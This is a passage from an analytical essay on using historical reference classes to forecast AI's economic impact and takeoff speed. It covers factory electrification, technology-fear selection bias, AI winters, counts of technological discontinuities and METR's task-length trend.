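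In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this changed after electric motors entered factories, probably in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they put a motor on each machine.

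Only the last step let them redesign the factory. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that this took so long because replacing old factories that still worked did not pay, and because power from electricity companies became much cheaper only after about 1914–1917.

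*Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, by Atack and Bateman, lists the capacity of electric motors in American factories. The shares below are their figures divided by Devine's totals. The last column, also from Devine's data, shows how much hourly output per worker had risen over the previous ten years.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
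|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Productivity took off only after motors supplied more than half of the power. But David and Wright attribute only part of the growth in the 1920s to electricity. The First World War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a new reason to use labour efficiently just as electricity made it easier. Productivity growth may have taken so long partly because labour had not yet become expensive.

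Individual companies could also gain sooner. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that manufacturers that adopted electricity raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. The national figures can therefore hide large gains among early adopters, which matters if the companies that build AI are also the first to use it.

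The comparison with electricity has had one success. According to Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, it helped economists understand and predict the delayed benefits of computers. But Krugman thinks people now rely on it too heavily. He would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and to the information technology boom, which faded after about ten years.

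The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Electric motors took about 36 years to go from their first use in a factory to supplying half of all factory power. After electricity prices fell, their share rose from less than half to 78% in about 15 years. For AI, the starting date could be the first programs of the 1950s, the revival of neural networks around 2012, or the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Someone who starts in the 1950s could argue that AI has already had its slow decades and is about to spread quickly, as motors did in the 1920s.

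### Which technologies count as general-purpose

Narayanan and Kapoor say people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Electricity, steam engines and computers are the usual examples.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six criteria for a general purpose technology. It must develop together with others that support it, make many further inventions possible, help to transform the economy and society, have no close substitute and have a wide range of uses. It also typically starts out crude and improves over time. They write that the electronic computer clearly did not meet these criteria in 1950 but clearly did by 1990.

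A forecaster in 1950 could therefore not have used the class of general-purpose technologies to predict what computers would do, because computers were counted in that class only after they had done it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb similarly acknowledge that economics can help explain when firms will adopt a general-purpose technology once someone has identified it, but offers little insight into when the next one will arrive.

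Technologies that stalled are not counted as general-purpose technologies. Bekar and his co-authors give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right features but never became efficient enough to spread. Fusion power and nanotechnology would also belong on a list of candidates drawn up in advance. Leaving out such cases makes it look too certain that AI will eventually transform the economy, a conclusion that Narayanan and Kapoor share with their opponents.

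Technologies that spread very fast tend to be missing too. About 9% of American homes had a television in 1950, and almost 90% had one in 1960. Families only had to buy a set and plug it in, whereas factory owners adopting electricity had to rebuild. Television rarely appears on lists of general-purpose technologies, because it prompted fewer inventions in other industries. To qualify, a technology must transform many industries, which usually takes decades, so choosing cases from these lists comes close to choosing slow ones.

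The pattern varies even among general-purpose technologies. Bekar and his co-authors show that only the earliest theories required a new general-purpose technology to cause a slump followed by a surge. Scholars also disagree about which technologies qualify. Some accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while others include lasers and mass production. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", and Prytkova and Vannuccini (2021) questioned whether AI qualifies.

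*AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe their thesis as an account of how technology affects society, can answer that doctors, courts and factories will have to change their routines however one classifies AI. This mechanism is a better argument than the list of precedents, but it doesn't establish how long the changes will take.

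### How fast people are adopting AI

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, accepts that many institutions will adopt AI slowly but argues that the boldest users will set the pace. In the project's scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The users who matter most in that scenario are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products. If AI speeds up their research enough, they could reach superintelligence while most offices are still deciding how to use AI.

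Electricity offers no close parallel to this, because using electric motors did not help factories discover better ways of making electricity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", like the microscope. They still expect its effect on productivity to depend on how fast companies adopt it, and companies have historically been slow to adopt such technologies.

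The AI Futures Project also argues that AI is unusually easy to adopt. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted software to detect sepsis had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can now type a question into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who later wrote a joint article with the group, put doctors' use of chatbots much lower. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

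Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company deploys a new ability by making it available to millions of people. Diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Netflix or Facebook. The chart stops before growth slowed, and ChatGPT apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. It also omits Threads, a social network that grew at least as quickly and then disappointed, so in this case it is the people arguing for rapid change who left out a failure.

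Their most striking figure has a similar weakness. They write that almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But the figure, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in August 2025, covered only people with free accounts. He said it had risen to 7% within days of a new release that chose the model automatically, and the guide acknowledges that this release increased use dramatically. The low figure was mostly evidence that the menu for choosing a model was awkward, which is a much smaller obstacle than having to replace the shafts in a factory.

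The best comparison with electric motors is probably the share of work done with AI, since the figures for motors measure their share of factory power. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A year later, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran the survey, found that about 55% of adults used generative AI and that its share of work hours had reached 5.7%, up from 4.1% in November 2024.

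Electric motors supplied 5% of factory power about 16 years after factories began using them. Generative AI took less than three years to reach a similar share of work hours. This suggests that early adoption has been several times faster for AI, although an hour spent with a chatbot is not equivalent to an hour of machine power.

The comparison does not cover the later stages, in which factory owners made most of their gains. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but the AI Futures Project could too, because its scenario depends on what happens inside a few companies before the wider economy changes much.

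### Technologies that people feared

Past warnings about new technologies are also used to argue that fears about AI are overblown. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave several examples at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church feared printing would make it lose control of its doctrine, and that people claimed train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that month in *Why AI Will Save the World*, beginning with the myth of Prometheus and the discovery of fire.

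The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, so they are probably doing the same with AI. But everything on these lists is still in use, and people tend to stop using technologies that prove too dangerous. Suppose people feared 100 technologies, 60 proved harmless and 40 harmful, and people later abandoned 35 of the harmful ones. Of the 65 still in use, 60 (92%) would be harmless. A writer who picked examples from everyday life would conclude that such fears are nearly always wrong, although they were right 40% of the time.

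Airships and leaded petrol would support the opposite conclusion. The British airship R101 crashed in France in 1930 and killed 48 of the 54 people on board. The American *Akron* went down at sea in 1933 and killed 73 of 76. The *Hindenburg* fire killed 36 people in 1937, and regular passenger service ended. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, but the United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. A list of airships, leaded petrol and asbestos would suggest that people should believe warnings about AI, but it would be just as selective as LeCun's.

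Some of the supposed false alarms were also correct. The Church did lose control of its doctrine after printing spread, though whether that was a disaster depends on one's view of the Reformation. Early trains killed many people, though not by suffocation as critics had feared. Railways became much safer because engineers and governments responded to accidents with better brakes and signals. Counting railways as a false alarm gives the critics no credit for warnings that people acted on.

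Few people have tried to check such lists systematically. In 2007 the environmental scientist Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues examined 88 cases that critics had described as regulators' false alarms, and concluded that only four were. Many of the others involved real risks or remained unresolved. These results don't give a general rate of false alarms, because the sample excludes warnings that everyone already accepted as correct and the unresolved cases are hard to judge. But they show how readily people call a warning a false alarm before anyone has established that it was false.

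Defenders of the argument can say that people learned to make most technologies safe by trial and error, and will do the same with AI. This prediction is reasonable if mistakes are small enough to learn from. The two sides disagree about whether mistakes with a very capable AI would be that small, and the history of steam engines is not enough to settle the question.

The historical record is biased against warnings of human extinction, and better archives couldn't correct this, because nobody would be left to record that a warning was right. Suppose humanity had developed ten technologies, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction. It would have had about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If each technology had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had about a 99% chance of surviving. In either case, any survivors would count all ten warnings as false alarms.

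This is an observation selection effect, like the ones that make it hard to infer how easily intelligence evolves. Survival still counts as evidence that the risks were small under the self-indication assumption, but it may provide no evidence under the self-sampling assumption if the universe is large. Near misses are more informative because they leave witnesses, and direct calculations are more informative too. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Instead of relying on the safety record of earlier inventions, they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and concluded that it could not.

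The AI Futures Project uses its own example, the early response to COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change that fast. The first group was right. The AI Futures Project asks whether this example is unfair, since other alarms, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing. It answers that it is only rejecting the idea that people should treat an uncertain danger as if it certainly didn't exist. One example is enough to reject that idea, but it can't show how often people who extrapolate a frightening curve are right.

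### AI winters and abandoned programmes

AI researchers have twice lost much of their funding after promising too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later, an American government committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and most of the funding for it soon disappeared. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to cut its support for AI. A second boom, in the 1980s, relied on programs that applied rules collected from human experts. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason, ended in the early 1990s without achieving its main goals.

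People call the periods when AI funding fell "winters" because it later recovered. When funding for an idea disappears for good, as it did for nuclear-powered aircraft, nobody calls it a winter, so the term covers only declines that were followed by recoveries. Sceptics who cite the winters introduce the opposite bias by selecting the collapses.

The base rate depends heavily on the period. Two winters in the 70 years since the field's founding workshop in 1956 are equivalent to one every 35 years. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

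$$1 - e^{-10/35} = 25\%$$

Counting only the years up to 1993, when the second winter was ending, raises this to about 42%. Counting only the years since 2012 gives no winters. Some predictions of another winter have also been false alarms. The researcher Filip Piekniewski announced in 2018 that one was "well on its way", and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind current AI, was "hitting a wall". AI investment and abilities grew a great deal afterwards.

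The winters can still support the claim that investors and governments may withdraw funding when results fall short of promises, but they are poor evidence that AI cannot do a particular task. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that language models have made it relatively trivial to build a translation program. The 1966 committee was right not to expect quick success in machine translation, but anyone who read its report as proof of a permanent limit was wrong.

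Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on another AI winter. In their guide, they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025, because they expect gradual effects even if AI keeps improving quickly. They did predict lasting limits in two areas, writing that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between the ten best forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters, who had been far ahead a year earlier. The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but by a much smaller margin.

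Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude from the AI winters that progress could slow again if researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen. But neglect can also set up a sudden advance. In 2012 a neural network got about 15% of the images wrong in a major recognition contest, while the best rival method got 26% wrong. This fits Christiano's rule that large jumps come where few people have been working, so the same winter can be used to argue for either gradual or sudden progress.

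Abandoned programmes raise a similar problem. Uber sold its driverless-car division in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. A sceptic could fairly cite all three as evidence that any one company's plan is likely to fail. But passengers needed only one company to succeed, and Waymo kept going and now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

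## Sudden jumps in technology, counted from two different lists

Most arguments about sudden or gradual change rest on a few cases that people had a reason to remember. Two projects tried to count sudden jumps instead. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked people for examples of sudden progress and measured as many as it could, finishing most of the work in 2020. For *Added techprior database* (2020), Nuño Sempere rated 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that its editors had compiled for other reasons. The first project found a very large jump in 32% of its trends, and the second found a big jump in 24% of its technologies. The two percentages measure different things, so they are not estimates of the same base rate.

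### How to measure a jump

A discontinuity is a jump in a technological measure far above its earlier trend, sized by the years of progress it delivers at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a simple example. Five years ago a measure stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. Now an invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, and five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend:

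$$\frac{800 - 600}{2} - 5 = 95 \text{ years}$$

Subtracting the elapsed time means that a field can make no progress for a century, then make the whole century's expected progress in one day, and register no jump.

The group classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and jumps of more than 100 years as large. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departed from it. When the earlier records are few or erratic, a new one will often fall far from any line drawn through them.

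If a measure grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works with doublings. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its strength, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That is 11 more doublings, or about 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and strengths and puts the jump at about 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

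Katja Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear reactor concerns a different jump from the one in explosives. The jump in explosives comes mostly from the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and would exist even if reactors started up slowly.

### What the 38 trends contained

AI Impacts gathered about 90 suggestions from Facebook, the question site Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It never finished examining about 50 of them, in many cases because it could not find data. The rest led to 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps:

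| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
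| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, for a military load | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing, for a military load | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

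Several of these had little practical value. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, the Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a city, and the first telegraph cable failed within about a month. Four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of how fast something can cross the Atlantic, so the twelve trends are not all independent evidence.

Some famous inventions produced no large jump. Penicillin put the decline in American syphilis deaths less than ten years ahead of its earlier trend, partly because treatment was already improving fast. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of communication cables rose fairly smoothly.

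Both of the AI trends were smooth by this standard. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, a period in which they overtook the human world champion. The ratings never jumped by ten years of progress at once. The most noticeable jump was four years of progress in 2008, when the Swedish association that keeps the ratings adopted a faster computer at about the same time as a much stronger program appeared.

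The other AI trend was the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, which a neural network, AlexNet, won by a wide margin in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend using the error rate, four years ahead using its logarithm, and six using its reciprocal. But the contest had run only twice before, and almost any type of curve can fit two points, so AlexNet is weak evidence for either a jump or smooth progress.

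AI Impacts warns that it looked for trends likely to contain jumps, a form of selection on the outcome, so 32% is at best a "loose upper bound" on how common they are. Two other limits of the study could bias the figure downward. The group studied some trends for only part of their history, and it required a clear earlier trend, which excludes jumps in technologies with poor records. For instance, it did not count the fall in book prices after the invention of printing because it was too unsure of the earlier prices.

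The group had described the base rate of large discontinuities as low in an earlier page on AGI. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common". She had taken the shortage of good suggested examples as a sign that jumps were rare, but the group then found many where it had not been looking.

The 32% also answers only one of several questions a forecaster might ask. The same data give very different figures for large, robust jumps:

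| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many areas of technology had at least one? | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| How many trends had at least one? | 12 of 38 (32%) |
| How much of all progress came from them? | 14% |
| How many new data points were one? | 1.4% |
| How often did a trend have one in a given year? | 0.1% |

The figures near the top of the table are the right starting point for estimating whether AI will ever jump. Many arguments about takeoff concern a narrower possibility, that a jump will carry AI past human level. If human level is just one point on a long scale, the 14% is a better starting figure for that, because it is roughly the chance that any given stretch of progress arrived in a jump. All five figures have the same selection problem.

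### Sempere's 50 technologies

Sempere wanted a sample that nobody had chosen for its jumps. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's material on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous:

| Judgement | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Big jump | 12 (24%) | Aviation, printing, radar, aluminium |
| Medium jump | 9 (18%) | Steam engines, glass, television |
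| Small jump | 11 (22%) | Batteries, candles, telescopes |
| Probably none | 18 (36%) | Photography, telephones, roller coasters |

He then guessed that a third of the 12 big jumps would pass the stricter test of being large and robust. That makes four out of 50, or 8%.

The list is much closer to a sampling frame than a collection of suggestions is, but it doesn't cover everything people have tried to invent. Most technologies get a history on Wikipedia because they succeeded, so the 24% mainly describes successful technologies. The list does include perpetual motion machines, which Sempere counted among the technologies without a jump. He acknowledged that Wikipedia's editors might favour well-known and English-speaking examples.

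The bigger weakness is that one person, Sempere, rated every technology after a brief look, without measuring any of them. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. The ratings in his database were informal. For aviation, he credits a big jump to the Wright brothers because they were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which describes the inventors rather than how far their machine departed from a trend. A later version of the file, *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, notes that cryptography is hard to rank on an absolute scale because how good a code is depends on the code-breakers it has to defeat. It still rates the one-time pad, a code that is unbreakable if used properly, as a plausible medium jump.

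Some ratings look doubtful when checked against a specific measure. Sempere counted transistors as a big jump because the MOSFET, invented in 1959, could eventually be made much smaller than earlier types. But early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable, and a reader pointed to figures from the economist William Nordhaus in which the cost of computing kept falling at almost the same rate around 1959. Petroleum may be a jump only in how much of it people used, and use of a better fuel always rises as it replaces a worse one.

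Powered flight raises a different problem, because there was no earlier speed record for an aeroplane to beat. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that when a measure rises from zero, the formula gives infinitely many years of progress. The group treats such beginnings separately, and its record of aircraft speeds starts with the first flights in 1903. Sempere counted them as jumps. The two lists therefore differ partly because AI Impacts and Sempere disagree about whether a new kind of machine is a discontinuity or just the start of a new trend.

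### Putting the two counts together

A researcher from AI Impacts replied to Sempere by tracing how a technology gets from the full set of inventions to the group's final list:

1. All technologies.
2. Those that somebody suggests might be discontinuous.
3. Those that still look promising after a quick check.
4. Those whose data show a jump of more than ten years.
5. Those whose jump is also large and robust.

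The 32% is the share of stage 3 that reaches stage 5. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of stage 1 that reaches stage 3. On this reading, the figures are two parts of one calculation, and multiplying them gives the share of all technologies that would pass every stage:

$$0.24 \times 0.32 = 7.7\%$$

This is close to Sempere's guess of 8%, but he chose his one-third with the group's 32% in mind, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

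The eight subjects that both projects looked at offer a more direct check. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible big jumps and the other as a possible medium one. The group had found three discontinuities among them, all large and robust. Leaving out the possible medium jump gives three of seven, or 43%, which would raise the combined figure to about 10%. But with only seven cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%, so the combined figure could be from 2% to 20% even if Sempere's 24% were exactly right. Sempere similarly noted in his reply that if the true share were 32%, two successes in eight and three in eight would be almost equally likely.

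The researcher also worried that the lists mixed broad fields with narrow ones. "Robotics" covers hundreds of machines, while "condoms" covers one simple product. A broad field could easily contain at least one jump even if jumps were rare in any single technology. Sempere sorted his list into broad and narrow fields and found big jumps in 24% of each, although medium jumps were more common in the broad ones (29% against 10%). The researcher thought that if AI is a broad field, the chance of a jump somewhere in it might be around 40%. That jump might be in something harmless, such as diagnosing cancer, rather than in the abilities that would matter in a takeoff.

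Sempere and a reader who expects gradual progress adjusted the odds of a jump for AI in opposite directions, and neither adjustment comes from the historical count. Sempere started from his count, which suggested about a 10% chance that a technology would ever have a large, robust jump. He raised this to about 30% for AI and admitted that he had not done so in a principled way. The reader argued that a 24% chance of a jump at some point in a field's history is compatible with 5% or less for a jump around human level, especially in a field where so many people are already looking for improvements.

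### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Even after someone has fixed the list of technologies, the number of jumps depends on what they measure and what trend they expect. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* shows this with the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. If progress was linear at first and then exponential, the ships' capacity made eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years. But the figures also fit an accelerating curve:

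$$\text{tonnage} = \frac{1}{(c \times \text{year} + d)^{1/3}}$$

Here *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. With a negative *c*, the bracket shrinks to zero in about 1869, and the expected size of a ship becomes infinite. On this curve, the warships made no jumps of ten years or more.

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the accelerating one. No ship from 1858 could have been further ahead of the accelerating trend, because that curve rises to infinity in 1869. Ships did not follow the curve, and about forty years passed before anyone built a longer one. But the curve did fit the earlier data, so someone in 1858 could have defended either figure. Roodman's model of the world economy raises the same difficulty.

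The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from seeds, shows how the choice of measure can affect whether an invention counts as a sudden jump. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 is one of the most famous inventions in American history. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day. But buyers also cared about cost and quality, and Whitney's gin damaged the fibres. AI Impacts could not tell whether the gin made a moderate jump in cost for a given value of cotton, and doubted that it made a large one. Some planters kept using older foot-powered gins for at least sixty years. American cotton production was already growing fast before 1793 and kept growing at about the same pace afterwards.

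Two obscure earlier gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each. The group suspects that it is missing the machines in between. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a historian's research summary, notes that very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself. Poor records can hide jumps, but they can also create false ones, because if several modest improvements go unrecorded, the next recorded machine will look like a leap.

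Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power by weight, which matters more when one aircraft has to destroy a city, but they may have been no improvement by cost. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. AI Impacts estimates that producing one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it was equivalent to, or $111,000 after sharing out the cost of the whole programme. The comparison favours TNT, because its figure covers only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb.

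The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a sudden jump in speed only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

In other cases, steady improvement appears as a jump because of how it is measured. Aircraft became faster every year after 1903, but none of that progress counted towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By 1919, when one made the crossing, aircraft were far faster than ships, so the record rose by sixteen years of progress at once. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first machine had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. She thinks a careful observer could have predicted the later jump in missile speeds by watching the range of rockets approach the width of the ocean.

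These cases give some support to Christiano and Cotra's rule that progress is smoother in measures many people are trying to improve. AI Impacts separated product "features", such as a ship's size, from measures of performance that are closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a gin can clean. Eleven of 16 feature trends had a large jump, robust or not, but none of the six performance trends did. Six trends is a small sample, and AI Impacts did not measure how much effort went into each trend. Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

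Her most useful finding for takeoff may be that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect continued fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

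### Patterns drawn from the first sample

Rick Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, used the same investigation to ask how important inventions usually arrive. He proposed four patterns:

- **The first version is almost always bad.** The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin could not make enough to save its first patient.
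- **Progress then speeds up.** The intensity of artificial light had doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the laser's invention in 1960, it doubled about every six months for over 15 years.
- **Lesser-known advances come first.** Engineers had made very bright lamps and explosive flashes before the laser.
- **Experts disagree until the end.** Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

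If AI follows these patterns, important new abilities will first appear in systems that work poorly, as Christiano claims, but much better systems will follow soon afterwards, which supports the other side of the takeoff debate.

Korzekwa acknowledges that he drew the patterns from technologies that were mostly investigated as candidates for discontinuities. People suggested these technologies because something about them had seemed to change abruptly, so it is not surprising that progress often sped up around the time of the invention. The selection matters less for the pattern that first versions were poor, since nobody nominated a technology because its prototype was bad. But the sample still favours inventions with an identifiable first version, which AI might never have. A reader objected that important technologies such as computers, guns and mobile phones developed more gradually,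 and Korzekwa agreed that this was basically right.

He gives about even odds that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. The third pattern may only reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000, when almost any invention would have followed a period of unusually fast progress. Computer chips are an exception to the second pattern, because they improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

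The clearest exception to the first pattern is the atomic bomb, which was devastating the first time anyone used it. Korzekwa attributes this to wartime secrecy and scarce materials, which forced the scientists to solve the practical problems before they could build anything. One critic replied that the physics of fission mattered far more, and that anyone free to choose the technology, the period and the measure could find whatever pattern they liked. Korzekwa's explanation still suggests that another exception is more likely when each attempt is extremely expensive, as it is in training a leading AI model, because developers then have a reason to make the first attempt work well.

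### The same measure applied to AI in 2026

Chess is no longer a very informative test of AI progress, and the ratings in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) end in 2023. A newer trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

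In February 2026 it put the figure at 6.6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about two months later. By AI Impacts' method, the newer model was about half a year ahead of the trend:

$$7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{14.5}{6.6}\right) - 2 \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

METR had few tasks hard enough to test the newer model, and its range of plausible values went up to 98 hours. Even 98 hours would have been a jump of only about two years.

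That is far below the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity, but the threshold is almost impossible to reach when the trend is already fast. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful per unit of weight as the best earlier explosives. An equally large improvement in METR's measure would equal about six and a half years of progress, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Ten years of progress would require tasks about 145,000 times as long. On an AI measure that had hardly moved for decades, a much smaller improvement could count as centuries of progress.

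A forecaster can use a count in years to judge how surprising a new result is, given the trend, but not how much difference the result makes. A reader of Sempere's count gave an example from around 2020, when leading AI projects cost about $100 million. A secret $1 trillion project would have cost ten thousand times as much but been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

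## Fixing the reference class before looking at the outcomes

The two counts of sudden jumps in technology produced rates from about 8% to 32%, and anyone who has seen them all can quote whichever suits the argument. More classes make this easier. Suppose a forecaster can pick from ten reasonable reference classes, and each has a 20% chance of showing a high rate of sudden change by accident. If the classes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

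$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 89\%$$

A forecaster who has seen the outcomes for several reference classes can pick one and present it alone without stating anything false. An obvious remedy is to choose the class and the counting rules before looking at the outcomes.

### Why every case belongs to many classes

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn asked whether John Smith, an imaginary fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one. Most Englishmen of fifty lived that long, but most people with tuberculosis did not. John Smith belongs to both groups and to countless others. His chance of survival seems to depend on which group one looks up, and nothing about him makes one group the correct choice. This is called the reference class problem.

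Philosophers had mostly treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects the other main accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. Someone who accepts any consistent set of beliefs can avoid the problem, but then can't say which beliefs are reasonable. Hájek's answer is that a probability always depends on a condition. John Smith has one chance of survival given that he is fifty and another given that he has tuberculosis, but he has no chance of survival independent of any condition.

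On this view, a fast takeoff could, without contradiction, have one probability given that AI is an invention and a different one given that AI is like the arrival of a more intelligent species. But a government preparing for AI still has to decide which probability to act on, and Hájek's argument provides no method for choosing.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, that might be Englishmen of the same age with the disease. But two equally narrow classes can give different answers, and adding enough details leaves a class with one member. The narrowest class for AI takeoff is completed AI takeoffs, which has no members.

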